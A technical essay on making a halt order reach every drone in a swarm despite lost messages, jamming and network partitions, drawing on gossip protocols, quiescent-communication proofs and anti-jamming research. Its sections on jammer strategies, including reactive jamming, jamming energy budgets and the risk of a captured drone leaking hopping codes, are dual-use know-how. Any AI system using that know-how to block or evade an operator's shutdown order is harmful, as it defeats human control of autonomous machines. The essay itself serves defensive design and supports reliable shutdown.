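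The total number of rounds for *n* units is log₂ *n* + ln *n* plus a constant. *Epidemic Algorithms for Replicated Database Maintenance* (Demers and colleagues, 1989), the classic study of gossip, gives this formula. Without the constant, it comes to about 11 rounds for 100 units and about 22 for 10,000. Lecture notes from the University of Illinois explain that no gossip algorithm with a fixed fan-out can do better than logarithmic growth, because if each unit contacts *k* peers per round, the number of informed units can multiply by at most *k* + 1 each round.

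Pull gossip finishes faster than push gossip. An uninformed unit stays uninformed only if it contacts another uninformed unit, so an uninformed share of *p* becomes *p*² after one round. Starting from half the swarm, the share falls to 25%, 6%, 0.4% and 0.002% over four rounds. A half-informed swarm of 100 therefore needs about four more rounds of pull gossip for a 99% chance that every unit is informed, compared with about ten of push gossip.

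But the squaring depends on every request getting an answer, and Demers and colleagues point out that even a small chance of failure changes the result. Both the request and the reply must get through, so a pull succeeds at most a quarter of the time when half of all messages are lost. Near the end, each round of pull gossip then leaves 75% of the uninformed units uninformed, compared with 61% for push gossip, which needs only one message to arrive. Push gossip is faster once the loss rate exceeds about 30%.

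Another advantage of pull gossip for halting is that the running units send the requests, so a stopped unit only has to listen and reply. A unit that hasn't heard of the halt order still asks its peers for new orders, so nobody needs to know in advance which units have missed it.

### Anti-entropy

In anti-entropy, pairs of machines periodically compare their stored data. Demers and colleagues worked on a Xerox network in which several hundred servers kept copies of the same directory. Each server regularly chose another at random, the two compared their contents, and the newer version of each entry replaced the older one. Unlike a flood, this process never ends, so each update eventually reaches every machine with probability 1, as long as every pair of machines has some chance of making contact.

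Comparing whole databases takes a lot of time and resources, and much of the work at Xerox went into making it more efficient. A swarm can avoid most of this overhead because its drones only need to compare one order number. Drones typically broadcast their positions several times a second anyway, and they could include the number in the same message. A drone that hears a neighbour announce an older number than its own would then broadcast the newer order.

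St-Onge, Varadharajan and colleagues (2017), in *ROS and Buzz*, built something similar for mixed groups of flying and ground robots. Each robot keeps a copy of a shared table, with a counter for each entry that increases whenever a robot changes it. Robots broadcast entries with their counters, and a receiver uses the counter to decide whether to pass the entry on. In simulations, six drones had to wait until the table contained an entry from each drone. They always succeeded, even when the network dropped 90% of packets, but took longer at higher loss rates. St-Onge and colleagues compared these times with those from outdoor tests with five or six robots, and estimated that the real links dropped between 75% and 90% of packets. They call this estimate pessimistic because it assumes a constant and uniform loss rate. Six drones is a small swarm, but the result suggests that repeated comparison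 can work over very poor links.

When a drone discovers an uninformed neighbour, it should send the order locally instead of starting a new flood. The Xerox servers originally mailed the correct entry to all sites whenever two servers disagreed. For a part of the directory stored at 300 sites, this could produce 90,000 messages in a night, enough to make mail and file transfer fail across the network.

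### How many units a rumour misses

Anti-entropy is thorough, but the units never stop exchanging messages. To spread updates quickly and then stop, Demers and colleagues used rumour mongering. An informed unit keeps sending the order to random peers, but each time it contacts a peer that already has the order, it stops relaying with probability 1/*k*. With a larger *k*, units relay for longer on average.

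This process can die out before it has reached everyone, and the share of units it misses is the residue. Let *s* be the share of units that lack the order and *i* the share that are actively relaying it. Then

d*s*/d*t* = −*si*

d*i*/d*t* = *si* − (1/*k*)(1 − *s*)*i*

The first equation holds because each active unit's message reaches an uninformed unit with probability *s*. That unit then becomes active, which gives the first term of the second equation. The last term accounts for senders that stop, with probability 1/*k*, after messaging a unit that already has the order.

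Dividing the second equation by the first removes time and leaves

d*i*/d*s* = −(*k* + 1)/*k* + 1/(*ks*).

At the start almost no unit has the order, so *s* is close to 1 and *i* close to 0. Integrating from there gives

*i* = ((*k* + 1)/*k*)(1 − *s*) + (1/*k*) ln *s*.

The rumour dies when *i* returns to zero, which happens at

*s* = exp(−(*k* + 1)(1 − *s*)).

A rumour with *k* = 1 misses about 20% of units, and one with *k* = 2 misses about 6%. In a swarm of 100, a rumour with *k* = 1 would leave about 20 units running even if no link ever lost a message, because the units stop relaying too early.

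Demers and colleagues also simulated a variant in which a unit stops after exactly *k* unnecessary contacts, in a network of 1,000 sites. It does somewhat better than the formula for random stopping:

| *k* | Units missed per 100, by the formula | Units missed per 100, simulated with a counter | Messages sent per unit, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 18 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 6 | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 2 | 1.1 | 4.5 |
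| 4 | 0.7 | 0.36 | 5.6 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 6.7 |

The simulated residue depends almost entirely on the number of messages. If the *n* units send an average of *m* messages each, a given unit misses all *nm* of them with probability (1 − 1/*n*)^(*nm*), or roughly *e*^(−*m*). Demers and colleagues found that this relationship holds for several rules about when to stop pushing, so a designer who wants fewer units to miss the order must mainly increase the number of messages.

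Under the worst rule simulated, each site sent the update to one random peer and then stopped sending, and the update missed 96% of the 1,000 sites. A unit might follow this rule by accident if it relays a shutdown order once and then halts. Only one site is active at a time, so the update travels along a single chain that ends when it reaches a site that already has it. In a swarm of 100, the order would reach about 13 units on average, and the other 87 would keep operating.

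### How many peers each unit should tell

In a simpler scheme, each unit forwards the order only the first time it receives it, to a fixed number of random peers. *Probabilistic Reliable Dissemination in Large-Scale Systems* (Kermarrec, Massoulié and Ganesh, 2003) proves that if this number, called the fan-out, is ln *n* + *c* in a large swarm of *n* units, the order reaches all of them with probability close to exp(−exp(−*c*)).

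The explanation starts with a single unit. The others send about *n*(ln *n* + *c*) messages to random targets, so the chance that none goes to this unit is about *e*^(−(ln *n* + *c*)), which equals *e*^(−*c*)/*n*. If each of the *n* units independently has this chance of being left out, the chance that none is left out is (1 − *e*^(−*c*)/*n*)^*n*, which approaches exp(−*e*^(−*c*)) as *n* grows. The order could also miss a whole group of units that send only to one another, but most of the proof shows that this adds almost nothing to the risk in a large swarm.

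For 100 units, ln *n* is 4.6. A 99% chance of reaching everyone requires *c* = 4.6 as well, so the fan-out must be about 9. The threshold is fairly sharp:

| Fan-out in a swarm of 100 | Approximate chance that every unit gets the order |
|---|---|
| 4.6 | 37% |
| 7 | 91% |
| 9.2 | 99% |
| 11.5 | 99.9% |

The required fan-out grows slowly with the size of the swarm. If the swarm is *e* (about 2.7) times as large, each unit needs to send only one more message, and a swarm of 1,000 units needs a fan-out of about 11.5 for the same 99%.

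If the links lose a share ε of messages independently, each unit must send 1/(1 − ε) times as many messages. At a loss rate of one half, the fan-out for 100 units rises to about 18. At nine tenths it rises to 92, so each unit has to contact nearly all the others and gossip amounts to flooding. On a radio channel, flooding then takes far fewer transmissions, because one broadcast reaches every unit in range.

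Large swarms can reduce traffic by gossiping mainly within groups. Suppose the 100 drones form ten squads of ten, and flooding reliably informs a whole squad once any member has the order. Kermarrec and colleagues' formula then requires each squad to send only about seven messages to other squads for a 99% chance of reaching them all, though the formula is rough for so few squads. In their simulations, however, grouped gossip deteriorated earlier than ordinary gossip as more units failed, because losing the few units with outside links can isolate a whole group.

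### When losses come together

The theorem assumes that losses are independent and that every unit can contact any other. Neither is generally true of a swarm.

Suppose the average loss rate is still one half, but ten of the 100 drones are in a cellar and lose 99% of the messages sent to them, while the rest lose about 45%. With a fan-out of 18, each drone in the cellar receives an average of 0.18 copies of the order, so it has about an 83% chance of missing it. At least eight of the ten will probably keep running. If the same average loss were spread evenly, there would be a 99% chance of stopping all 100. Raising the fan-out helps much less than sending one drone to the cellar door to relay the order.

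Losses can also cluster in time. A drone that banks away from its neighbours may receive nothing for two seconds and then receive everything. If its neighbours all relay the order only during those two seconds, it will never receive the order. If they spread the same number of copies over a minute, it probably will.

Gossip can also fail when units contact nearby peers more often than distant ones. Peers in radio range are usually nearby, so researchers model wireless sensor networks as random geometric graphs, in which only units close to one another have a link, as *A fair comparison of gossip algorithms* does. Demers and colleagues describe two sites that are close together and somewhat farther from all the others. An update starts at one site, which sends it to the other. Each may then choose the other several times in a row, find that it already has the update, and stop relaying, so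 the update never reaches the remaining sites.

This can happen on real networks. When Demers and colleagues simulated push gossip on the layout of the Xerox network, with a mild preference for nearby sites, they had to raise *k* to 36 before the update reached every site in all 200 trials. With a stronger preference, the simulations did not finish overnight. Combining push and pull was far less sensitive to these conditions. They still recommend anti-entropy as a backup, and a swarm has even more reason to use one because its layout changes while the order is spreading. A jammer can also choose where and when messages are lost, which makes the independence assumption even less accurate.

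### Lazy and eager relaying

Davis, Chung and colleagues (2016), in *Consensus-based data sharing for large-scale aerial swarm coordination in lossy communications environments*, designed two sharing algorithms specifically for flying swarms and tested them in simulation and in live flight. Each drone has some data that all the others need. In every round, it broadcasts a list of the drones whose data it still lacks, and the algorithms differ in who responds:

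- In the lazy algorithm, a drone responds only to requests for its own data.
- In the eager algorithm, it sends any requested data it has, including data it received from others.

Lazy sharing requires every drone to eventually hear a halt order from its original source, while under eager sharing each drone that has received the order also passes it on.

When 90% of messages are lost, a request and its reply both get through only 1% of the time, so a drone that depends on one source waits 100 rounds on average. If 50 informed drones are in range and can all respond, its chance of receiving the order is about 40% in each round, not counting replies to other drones that it overhears.

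Simulations by Davis and colleagues support this reasoning. *Adaptive Data Sharing Algorithm for Aerial Swarm Coordination in Heterogeneous Network Environments* (Zhang, Zhang and Yi, 2019) summarizes the results. At loss rates of 25% and 50%, eager sharing was slightly faster but sent far more data. At 75% and 90%, it finished so much sooner that it also sent less.

In *Transmitter-Selection aided Adaptive Consensus-Based Data Sharing for UAV Swarms*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues later simulated moving drones and added a compromise. In their adaptive algorithm, every drone that can answer a request starts a timer, and drones with better links to the requester set shorter timers. The drone whose timer runs out first announces that it will reply, and the others stay silent.

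| Simulated swarm | Lazy | Eager | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight drones, 20% to 70% loss | 2.9 rounds, 18 bytes | 2.7 rounds, 49 bytes | 3.1 rounds, 26 bytes |
| Eight drones, 70% to 90% loss | 40.4 rounds, 425 bytes | 11.3 rounds, 184 bytes | 13.8 rounds, 185 bytes |
| Two groups of five merging | 15.4 rounds, 183 bytes | 7.2 rounds, 150 bytes | 10.0 rounds, 137 bytes |

The byte counts are averages per drone. In the high-loss test, at two rounds a second, exchanging data from all eight drones took about 20 seconds with lazy sharing and 6 with eager sharing. A single halt order should spread faster.

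The absolute number of rounds depends heavily on the set-up. In the earlier simulations by Zhang and colleagues, lazy sharing took 1,784 rounds at high loss and eager sharing took 97. Those simulations placed eight drones in a circle, and *adjacent* drones started with a loss rate of about 90%, so drones on opposite sides could barely communicate. Lazy sharing had to wait for data to get through those worst links, while eager sharing could pass it round the circle. Neither simulation included interference from other transmitters.

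Eager relaying is the better choice for a halt order. When packet loss is low, it wastes a few dozen bytes per drone, which hardly matters for a message sent once in a mission. When loss is high, it may save many seconds of unwanted flight. The adaptive algorithm's savings are probably not worth the extra step, since the drone that gets to reply may have its reply lost.

### Why the relays cannot simply fall silent

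Eager relaying works only if informed units keep relaying, and units that have stopped may no longer do so. Kermarrec and colleagues simulated this case, because their "faulty" units receive the message but do not pass it on. In a group of 10,000 with a fan-out of 13, the message still reached close to 100% of the units when half were faulty, but it rarely reached all of them. With half the senders silent, the *e*^(−*m*) rule predicts that about 15 units will miss the message. This matters more for a halt order than for a news service, because those 15 machines would keep running.

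In general, no protocol can guarantee that units will relay the order until all of them have it and then go quiet. Aguilera, Chen and Toueg (2000) proved this in *On Quiescent Reliable Communication*, which calls a protocol quiescent if it eventually stops sending messages. Suppose links are fair-lossy, messages may take any length of time, and at most one unit may crash. Then no quiescent protocol can guarantee that a message from one working unit reaches another, unless the units have some source of information about crashes.

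The proof compares two situations:

1. Drone A has the order and must pass it to Drone B, but B has just crashed. The protocol is quiescent, so A eventually gives up, after sending perhaps 1,000 copies.
2. B is working perfectly, but the link happens to lose exactly those 1,000 copies and anything that B sends in the meantime. A observes the same silence as before, so it gives up after the same 1,000 copies. B never receives the order.

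The link in the second situation is still fair-lossy, because it lost only finitely many messages and would have delivered the order if A had kept sending it. The result therefore holds even for links guaranteed to lose only finitely many messages. If A sent a million copies before giving up, the failure would be rarer but still possible.

A failure detector can solve this problem, but the usual kind, which lists units suspected of having failed, would eventually have to become completely accurate. Aguilera and colleagues show this, and also that nobody can build such a detector when messages may take arbitrarily long. They propose a simpler one, called Heartbeat, which uses neither time-outs nor lists of suspected units. Every unit regularly broadcasts a short "I am alive" message, and its neighbours count how many they receive.

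Drone A then sends B another copy of the order only if B has not acknowledged it and B's count has risen since the last copy. A does not have to decide whether B has crashed. If B has crashed, its count stops rising and A stops sending. If B is working, the count keeps rising and A keeps sending until a copy gets through and B's acknowledgement comes back.

The heartbeats never stop, so the swarm isn't silent, but drones that broadcast their positions already send an equivalent signal. A halted drone could stay quiet until it hears a position report from a drone that is still flying, and then send the order. It would spend almost no energy trying to reach drones that have crashed or left the area.

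The method assumes that the network never splits permanently. Aguilera, Chen and Toueg (1999) extend it to networks that can split permanently in *Using the heartbeat failure detector for quiescent reliable communication and consensus in partitionable networks*. *Self-stabilizing Uniform Reliable Broadcast* (2020), which deals with machines whose memory may become corrupted, also assumes a heartbeat service.

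A drone that stops sending must still keep the order in memory, since a silent neighbour may only be slow and its heartbeat may resume. Aguilera and colleagues note that, in practice, a system will eventually remove a silent machine from the group and can then discard the messages waiting for it. A swarm shouldn't discard a halt order this way, because the order takes up only a few dozen bytes and the removed drone may still be flying.

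A drone that has fallen silent can still answer when it hears something, while one that has switched off its radio cannot. Aguilera and colleagues use a result from Koo and Toueg's *Effects of Message Loss on Distributed Termination* (1987) to show that if every unit must eventually switch off for good, no protocol can guarantee delivery over lossy links, even with heartbeats and no crashes. Suppose drone A keeps its radio on until drone B acknowledges the order, and B sends ten acknowledgements and then switches off. If the link loses all ten, A can never switch off. If A instead gives up after an hour, it may abandon a drone that never got the order. Guaranteed delivery therefore requires at least one drone to be ready to keep its radio on indefinitely.

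Batteries run out, so someone has to decide when a halted drone should stop resending the order. Chu and Halpern's *A Decision-Theoretic Approach to Reliable Message Delivery* approaches this decision by assigning a cost to each message and to each moment of waiting. It shows that if the receiver may have crashed, the expected cost of even one reliable delivery is infinite without heartbeats but can be finite with them. By this reasoning, a halted drone should keep resending the order as long as the expected harm from a drone still running outweighs the value of the remaining battery. For a swarm near people, that probably means until the battery is empty.

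### Death certificates

A unit that was out of contact during the halt can restart the mission. Many swarms spread tasks by gossip, just as they might spread a halt order. Suppose the shared list contains the task "patrol sector 4", and the drones delete that task when they receive the halt order. An hour later, Drone 63 returns from behind a hill with the old list and compares it with its neighbours' lists. Theirs don't contain the task, so anti-entropy treats it as a new entry and copies it to them. If the drones are able to restart, they resume the patrol.

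Demers and colleagues met this problem with deleted directory entries, which kept being "resurrected" by old copies because gossip can spread a fact but not the absence of one. They replaced each deleted entry with a death certificate, a timestamped record that the entry no longer exists. The certificate spreads like any other data and cancels any older copy of the entry it reaches.

A halt order should act as the mission's death certificate, so halted drones must keep the order and its number rather than reset to a blank state. When Drone 63 returns and offers them its patrol, they find that the task is older than the halt, reject it and send Drone 63 the order. Drone 63 then stops, and the mission does not restart. The record must also survive a battery change, because a drone that restarts with an empty memory would accept the patrol.

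The Xerox servers could not keep all their certificates forever. Discarding them after a fixed time, such as 30 days, was simple, but an old entry that reappeared later would spread again. Demers and colleagues proposed keeping dormant copies at a few randomly chosen sites for much longer. If an old entry reaches one of these sites, the site reactivates the certificate and spreads it again. With *r* such sites, once half the servers have failed, the chance that all copies are gone is 2^(−*r*). A swarm has less need for this because every drone can keep the latest halt order permanently.

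The Xerox design's rule for repeating an old deletion does apply to a swarm. A woken certificate needs a fresh timestamp to spread, but a fresh timestamp would also cancel any entry legitimately restored since the deletion. Demers and colleagues therefore gave each certificate two timestamps, the original to determine what it cancels and another to control how it spreads. Likewise, a drone that repeats halt order 7 to a late arrival must keep the number 7. If it reissued the order as number 9, it would override a genuine resume order numbered 8. Signed orders prevent this mistake, since only the operator can sign a new number.

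### Relay first or stop first

When a drone receives the halt order, it can stop at once or relay the order first. If stopping also switches off its radio, this choice determines how far the order travels.

If every unit stops and turns off its radio as soon as it receives the order, only the units that hear the operator directly will stop. If the operator reaches two drones in the ten-by-ten grid, those two land and the other 98 keep flying. The operator can't fix this by repeating the order, because the two drones that could have relayed it are now off.

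Relaying the order before obeying it adds little delay. In the grid at 50% loss, four copies from each drone give a better than 99% chance that every drone receives at least one from a neighbour. At 90% loss, each drone must send 22. If a transmission takes ten milliseconds, 22 copies take about a fifth of a second, in which a drone flying at ten metres per second travels just over two metres. That distance is usually acceptable over an open field but may not be beside a person, where a drone might reasonably send one copy and stop after travelling ten centimetres.

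But correlated losses defeat a short burst followed by silence. A neighbour that is out of contact for two seconds misses all 22 copies. The drone could spread its copies over a minute, but then it would have to keep flying for a minute after receiving an order to stop.

A drone can both stop immediately and relay the order for as long as its battery lasts if its radio stays on after its motors shut off. A hovering multicopter typically draws hundreds of watts and a small radio draws only a few, so the energy for five more minutes of flight would run the radio for hours. The stopped drone can also listen for position reports from drones that are still flying, send them the order, and keep a drone that arrives late from restarting the mission. For software agents, a small supervising process can do the same job after the agent has stopped.

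A landed drone is a worse relay than a flying one because the ground, grass and buildings block its signal. It may lose contact with neighbours whose signals it could easily receive from 50 metres up. With a soft stop, a drone descending from that height at two metres per second has 25 seconds to repeat the order from the air without delaying its own shutdown. A hard stop leaves only about three seconds of falling, and the radio may not survive the landing.

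## Jamming and broken networks

A jammer transmits noise on the frequencies a receiver uses. The halt order still reaches the drone's antenna, but the radio cannot pick it out of the noise. Relays help here too, because radio signals weaken so quickly with distance that a weak transmitter nearby can overpower a strong jammer farther away.

### Why a close relay gets through

Whether a drone receives the order depends on the strength of the signal relative to the noise at the drone's own position. The U.S. Air Force Academy's *Electronic Warfare* gives this ratio for open air, where both weaken with the square of the distance:

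*S*/*J* = (*P*ₜ*G*ₜ/*R*ₜ²) / (*P*ⱼ*G*ⱼ/*R*ⱼ²)

*P* is the transmitted power, *G* is the antenna gain (how strongly the antenna concentrates its power towards the receiver) and *R* is the distance to the receiver. The subscript t stands for the transmitter and j for the jammer.

Suppose Drone 17 is 2 km from the operator and 1 km from a jammer. The operator transmits 1 watt and the jammer 10 watts, with similar antennas. Then *S*/*J* = (1/2²)/(10/1²) = 1/40, so the noise at Drone 17 is 40 times as strong as the order. Drone 18, 50 metres from Drone 17, has already received the order and relays it. Drone 18 transmits only a tenth of a watt, but *S*/*J* = (0.1/0.05²)/(10/1²) = 4, so its signal at Drone 17 is four times as strong as the noise.

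In this example, the signal and the noise are equally strong when the relay is 100 metres away. JED's *Jamming Efficacy of Communications Links* calls this the parity distance. It is proportional to the jammer's distance from Drone 17, so moving the jammer from 1 km to 500 metres away reduces it to 50 metres. If the drones fly 80 metres apart, they can probably still relay the order with the jammer at 1 km but not at 500 metres.

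Distance matters even more for radios near the ground, where signals weaken with roughly the fourth power of distance once they have travelled far enough. In JED's example, a receiver picks up a jammer 4 km away about twice as strongly as a friendly radio 3 km away. To match the jammer's signal, the radio must move to within 2.5 km of the receiver, or within 1.9 km if the jammer moves a kilometre closer.

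Jamming affects receivers, not transmitters, so a link may work in only one direction. A drone beside the jammer may keep reporting its position to a distant operator while receiving nothing. If the jammer is beside the operator, the drones may receive the order and stop, but the operator won't receive their replies.

*Anti-Jamming based on Null-Steering Antennas and Intelligent UAV Swarm Behavior* (2025) warns that losing one link can cascade into a loss of communication across the whole swarm. This is a real danger for drones strung out in a line, but a dense swarm that floods the order can usually route it around the lost link. To block the order, a jammer then has to cover enough drones to cut one part of the swarm off from the rest.

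### Spread spectrum and frequency hopping

The U.S. Air Force Academy's *EP for Communications* explains that encryption hides a message's content but does not stop jamming, because a jammer only has to overpower the signal that carries the message. The usual defence is to spread the signal over a much wider band of frequencies than the data needs.

In direct-sequence spread spectrum, the sender multiplies each bit by a fast, random-looking sequence of pulses called chips. The receiver multiplies what it receives by the same sequence, which gathers the signal back into a narrow band and spreads the noise over a wide one. With *N* chips per bit, the signal-to-noise ratio rises by a factor of *N*. The operator's order to Drone 17 was 40 times weaker than the noise, so 64 chips per bit would make it 1.6 times as strong as the noise, and 1,000 chips would make it 25 times as strong.

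In frequency hopping, the sender and receiver jump between channels in a shared secret order. A jammer that doesn't know the order can concentrate on one channel and miss most of the hops, or cover the whole band with less power on each channel. According to the U.S. Air Force Academy's *Electromagnetic Attack*, a jammer that covers ten times the bandwidth loses roughly nine tenths of its power in the channel in use. A jammer can also sweep across the band at full strength. *Ultra-CAN* (2026) describes an eight-channel system in which a sweeping jammer hits about one transmission in eight, one that covers a quarter of the channels hits a quarter, and one that covers the whole band hits them all.

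These jammers transmit whether or not anyone is sending. *A Survey of UAV Communication Networks* (2026) distinguishes this constant jamming from reactive jamming, which starts only once the jammer has detected a transmission. A reactive jammer saves energy and can follow a hopping signal to its new channel, but it needs time to detect each hop. Distance adds to the delay. If the path from the sender through the jammer to the receiver is 3 km longer than the direct path, the noise arrives at least 10 microseconds after the signal, as long as the fastest hops in *Ultra-CAN* last.

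### Why a short order is easier to protect

A halt order can be sent slowly because it contains little data. A radio that transmits 10 million chips per second can send a signed 640-bit order in 64 milliseconds, using 1,000 chips per bit. At the same chip rate, a video stream of 2 million bits per second can use only five chips per bit, so a much weaker jammer can block it.

The operator can also add redundant bits to the order so that a receiver can correct errors. Pöpper, Strasser and Čapkun report in *Jamming-resistant Broadcast Communication without Shared Keys* that suitable codes tolerate errors in up to about 13% of a message. A reactive jammer that takes too long to detect the order therefore cannot corrupt enough of it to make it unreadable. Telemetry could use the same codes, but the extra bits would add up in a continuous stream.

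Repetition is also more useful for halt orders than for telemetry. A halt order that arrives a minute late still stops the drone, but a position report that late is almost useless because it goes out of date within seconds.

The earlier figure of 88 broadcasts, for a 99% chance of reaching all 100 drones at an independent loss rate of nine tenths, comes from solving for the number of repeats *k*:

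(1 − 0.9^*k*)^100 ≥ 0.99

0.9^*k* ≤ 1 − 0.99^(1/100) ≈ 0.0001005

*k* ≥ ln(0.0001005)/ln(0.9) ≈ 87.4

At ten milliseconds each, the 88 broadcasts take less than a second.

This calculation is far too optimistic under jamming, because a jammer that was on ten milliseconds ago is almost certainly still on. Suppose the first copy fails with probability 0.9, and each later copy fails with probability 0.999 if all the earlier ones did. A drone then misses all 88 copies with probability 0.9 × 0.999^87, or about 82%, compared with less than one in ten thousand if losses were independent. Since the same noise covers many drones, most of the swarm may miss the order together.

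Spreading the copies over time helps against a jammer that switches on and off. If the jammer is on for nine minutes in every ten, 88 copies sent within one second will probably all fail, but the same copies spread evenly over ten minutes will include about nine in the quiet minute. This can delay the order by up to nine minutes. Spreading the copies may not help against a reactive jammer. If it can recognize the halt order, it can destroy every copy and let the position reports through, so the link looks healthy on the operator's screen.

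### Jammers with limited energy

In *Of malicious motes and suspicious sensors*, Gilbert, Guerraoui and Newport (2008) studied how long a jammer with limited energy can delay communication between two honest radios. The jammer can make β broadcasts, but the radios do not know β. In each round, the jammer may drown out a message or replace it with a fake. It can delay communication for at least 2β + lg|*V*|/2 rounds, where *V* is the set of possible messages and lg is the logarithm to base 2.

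The jammer can cause two rounds of delay per broadcast because silence also carries information. If the sender transmits in a given round to mean "stop" and stays silent to mean "carry on", the jammer can fake a transmission when the true message is "carry on" and do nothing when it is "stop", so the receiver hears the same thing either way. The jammer has to broadcast for only one of the two messages in each such round, so over 2β rounds, β broadcasts are enough for at least one of the messages.

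A signature removes this advantage because the jammer can no longer fake the sender's transmissions and has to jam every copy instead. Gilbert and colleagues note that communication then takes only β + 1 rounds. Signing a halt order therefore roughly halves how long such a jammer can block it, and it also protects against false orders.

*A Resource-Competitive Jamming Defense* (King, Pettie and colleagues, 2012) gives a way to get a message past a jammer with less energy than sending in every time slot, which would use as much energy as the jammer does. Sending, listening or jamming uses one unit of energy per time slot. If the jammer uses *T* units, the sender and the receiver each use on average at most a constant times *T*^0.62 + 1, and the message is certain to arrive eventually. The sender and receiver don't need to know *T*. The jammer may know their algorithm and all their past actions,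 but not their future random choices.

In these schemes, the sender transmits and the receiver listens in only a few slots, chosen at random. Suppose each chooses 300 of 10,000 slots. On average, they have nine slots in common. If the jammer blocks half of all slots, an average of 4.5 shared slots remain, and the chance that none remain is about 1%. The jammer has to be active in 5,000 slots, while the sender and receiver are each active in only 300. If the message still fails to arrive, they try again over a longer period.

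A large swarm can do this with even less energy per drone, because the drones that have the order help to spread it. *Broadcasting Competitively against Adaptive Adversary in Multi-channel Radio Networks* (Chen and Zheng, 2020) studies *n* units that share *C* channels and hop between them at random. Against a jammer with a large energy budget *T*, every unit receives the message within a time proportional to *T*/*C* and uses about √(*T*/*n*) energy, apart from logarithmic factors. Chen and Zheng also prove that no method that divides the energy use equally among the units can use much less.

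For a jammer with a million units of energy, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, these formulas give:

| Setting | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One link, unsigned messages (Gilbert and colleagues) | 2β rounds of delay | 2,000,000 rounds |
| One link, signed messages (Gilbert and colleagues) | β rounds of delay | 1,000,000 rounds |
| One link, random slots (King and colleagues) | *T*^0.62 energy for each radio | About 5,000 units |
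| 100 drones, ten channels (Chen and Zheng) | √(*T*/*n*) energy for each drone | 100 units |
| The same | *T*/*C* slots of delay | 100,000 slots |

The energy savings are large, but the delay is a problem for a halt order. With ten-millisecond slots, 100,000 slots last about 17 minutes, and with a single channel the delay would be almost three hours. No protocol can avoid this, because the jammer can block all ten channels until its energy runs out. Transmitting at 10 watts for three hours uses about 30 watt-hours, or a few times that with an inefficient amplifier, which one or two laptop batteries can supply. A jammer on a vehicle with a generator can outlast any drone.

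These schemes are therefore most useful to drones that have already landed. A landed drone can keep listening or transmitting in a few random slots for hours, then reach a neighbour when the jammer's battery fails. A drone in the air spends far more energy on its motors than on its radio, so it might as well listen all the time.

*Fully Energy-Efficient Randomized Backoff* (2023) gives a newer result for many units trying to send messages on one channel, as 100 drones might when they confirm that they have stopped. If there are *N* messages and the jammer blocks *J* slots, each message almost certainly requires at most a constant times log⁴(*N* + *J*) slots of sending or listening. This limit grows much more slowly than a square root but, leaving out constants, is lower only beyond about 200 billion slots. For a million slots, the fourth power of the natural logarithm is about 36,000, while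 the square root is 1,000. The result assumes that the jammer must decide whether to block a slot before it sees who is transmitting.

A reactive jammer is more dangerous because it can save its energy for transmissions that would otherwise succeed. King and colleagues show that their method still works against one if there is enough other traffic on the channel. A swarm can therefore make halt orders look like its ordinary encrypted messages, so that the jammer has to attack them all. But a slow, heavily spread order doesn't look like ordinary traffic, so the operator should probably send both a disguised order and a spread one.

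### When a captured drone knows the hopping pattern

Spread spectrum resists jamming only while the jammer doesn't know the code. A broadcast to 100 drones needs a code that all 100 share, so an enemy who captures one drone may be able to read the code from its memory and jam the other 99. Replacing the code is difficult because the operator would have to send the new one over the jammed link.

One remedy is to avoid using a secret that all the drones share. *Thwarting inside jamming attacks on wireless broadcast communications* (Liu, Lazos and Krunz, 2011) describes replacing the broadcast with separate transmissions to individual receivers at different frequencies and times. If each drone had its own hopping pattern, a captured drone would reveal only its own. But the operator might then have to send the order 100 times instead of once, and relays would need their own patterns.

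Pöpper and colleagues remove the secret code altogether. In their method, uncoordinated direct-sequence spread spectrum:

1. The operator signs the order, picks a code at random from a public list and transmits the order with it.
2. Each drone records everything on the channel, then tries the codes on the list until one produces a readable message.
3. The drone checks the signature and discards the message if it is false.
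4. The operator repeats the order with a new random code each time.

The jammer has the same list of codes, but it must find the right one while the order is still being transmitted, whereas the drones can take as long as they need afterwards. A captured drone gives the enemy only the public list and the key for checking signatures, neither of which helps much with jamming. The method doesn't hide the order from eavesdroppers, but a halt order, like the emergency alerts Pöpper and colleagues had in mind, rarely needs to be secret.

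Strasser, Pöpper and Čapkun also worked on uncoordinated frequency hopping, in which the sender and receiver hop between channels at random and communicate when they land on the same one. With 50 channels and 500 hops per second, that happens about ten times a second, or five if a jammer blocks half the channels. Each match lasts two milliseconds, so the sender has to split any order that takes longer to transmit.

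Both methods are slow. Pöpper and colleagues calculated that, under heavy jamming, a message would reach ten receivers in less than 30 seconds on average. Their prototype, which improved the signal relative to the noise by a factor of about 126, needed less than 20 seconds to receive a typical message. Faster processors would shorten these times but would also help a jammer that searches for the code. A drone flying at ten metres per second covers 300 metres in 30 seconds. The operator should therefore use the fast shared code first and run the uncoordinated method alongside it, in case someone has leaked the code.

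### Getting the order across a partition

If jamming or distance splits the swarm, a new communication path must be built. In *Failure-Tolerant Connectivity Maintenance for Robot Swarms* (Varadharajan, Adams and Beltrame, 2019), robots form a chain from a base to a distant worker. Each robot stays within radio range by moving as if springs connected it to its neighbours. When a robot in the chain fails, the robots on either side move towards each other until they reconnect. In simulations, the chains still reached their targets when up to 70% of their robots failed.

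Poor links slow this process down because the robots have to negotiate over them. *Swarm Relays* applies the idea to mixed teams of ground and flying robots. In its simulations, robots took an average of 33.5 seconds to reach targets ten metres away with no packet loss, and 112.8 seconds with 60% packet loss. With real robots, flying teams typically needed about 40 seconds and ground teams about 100.

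Robots can also prepare alternative routes before a relay fails. *Proactive—reactive detection and mitigation of intermittent faults in robot swarms* (Oğuz, Garone and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which each robot maintains a backup path to the leader and compares the information it receives along the two paths. If the difference suggests a fault, the robot temporarily switches to the backup. The method worked in formations of 20 robots. It would add little to a flooded halt order, which already takes every available path, and it can't help when a partition has cut every path.

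Moving drones to repair a network conflicts with the halt order, since the drones that close the gap must keep flying after the operator has told them to stop. A designer could let a few drones stay up as relays for a limited time while the rest land immediately. *Anti-Jamming based on Beam-Steering Antennas and Intelligent UAV Swarm Behavior* (2025) combines movement with antennas that focus in the desired direction. A better antenna raises *G*ₜ in the formula above, so the relay doesn't have to come as close.

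A drone can also store the order and fly it across the gap. If a jammer has cut off 30 drones 1.5 km away, a courier flying at 15 metres per second reaches them in 100 seconds. If the group can still relay messages internally, the courier needs to come within the parity distance of only one drone. Anti-entropy then delivers the order without any special software, because the courier's order number is higher than the group's. The courier needs the group's approximate location, and it may crash on the way, so sending two is safer.

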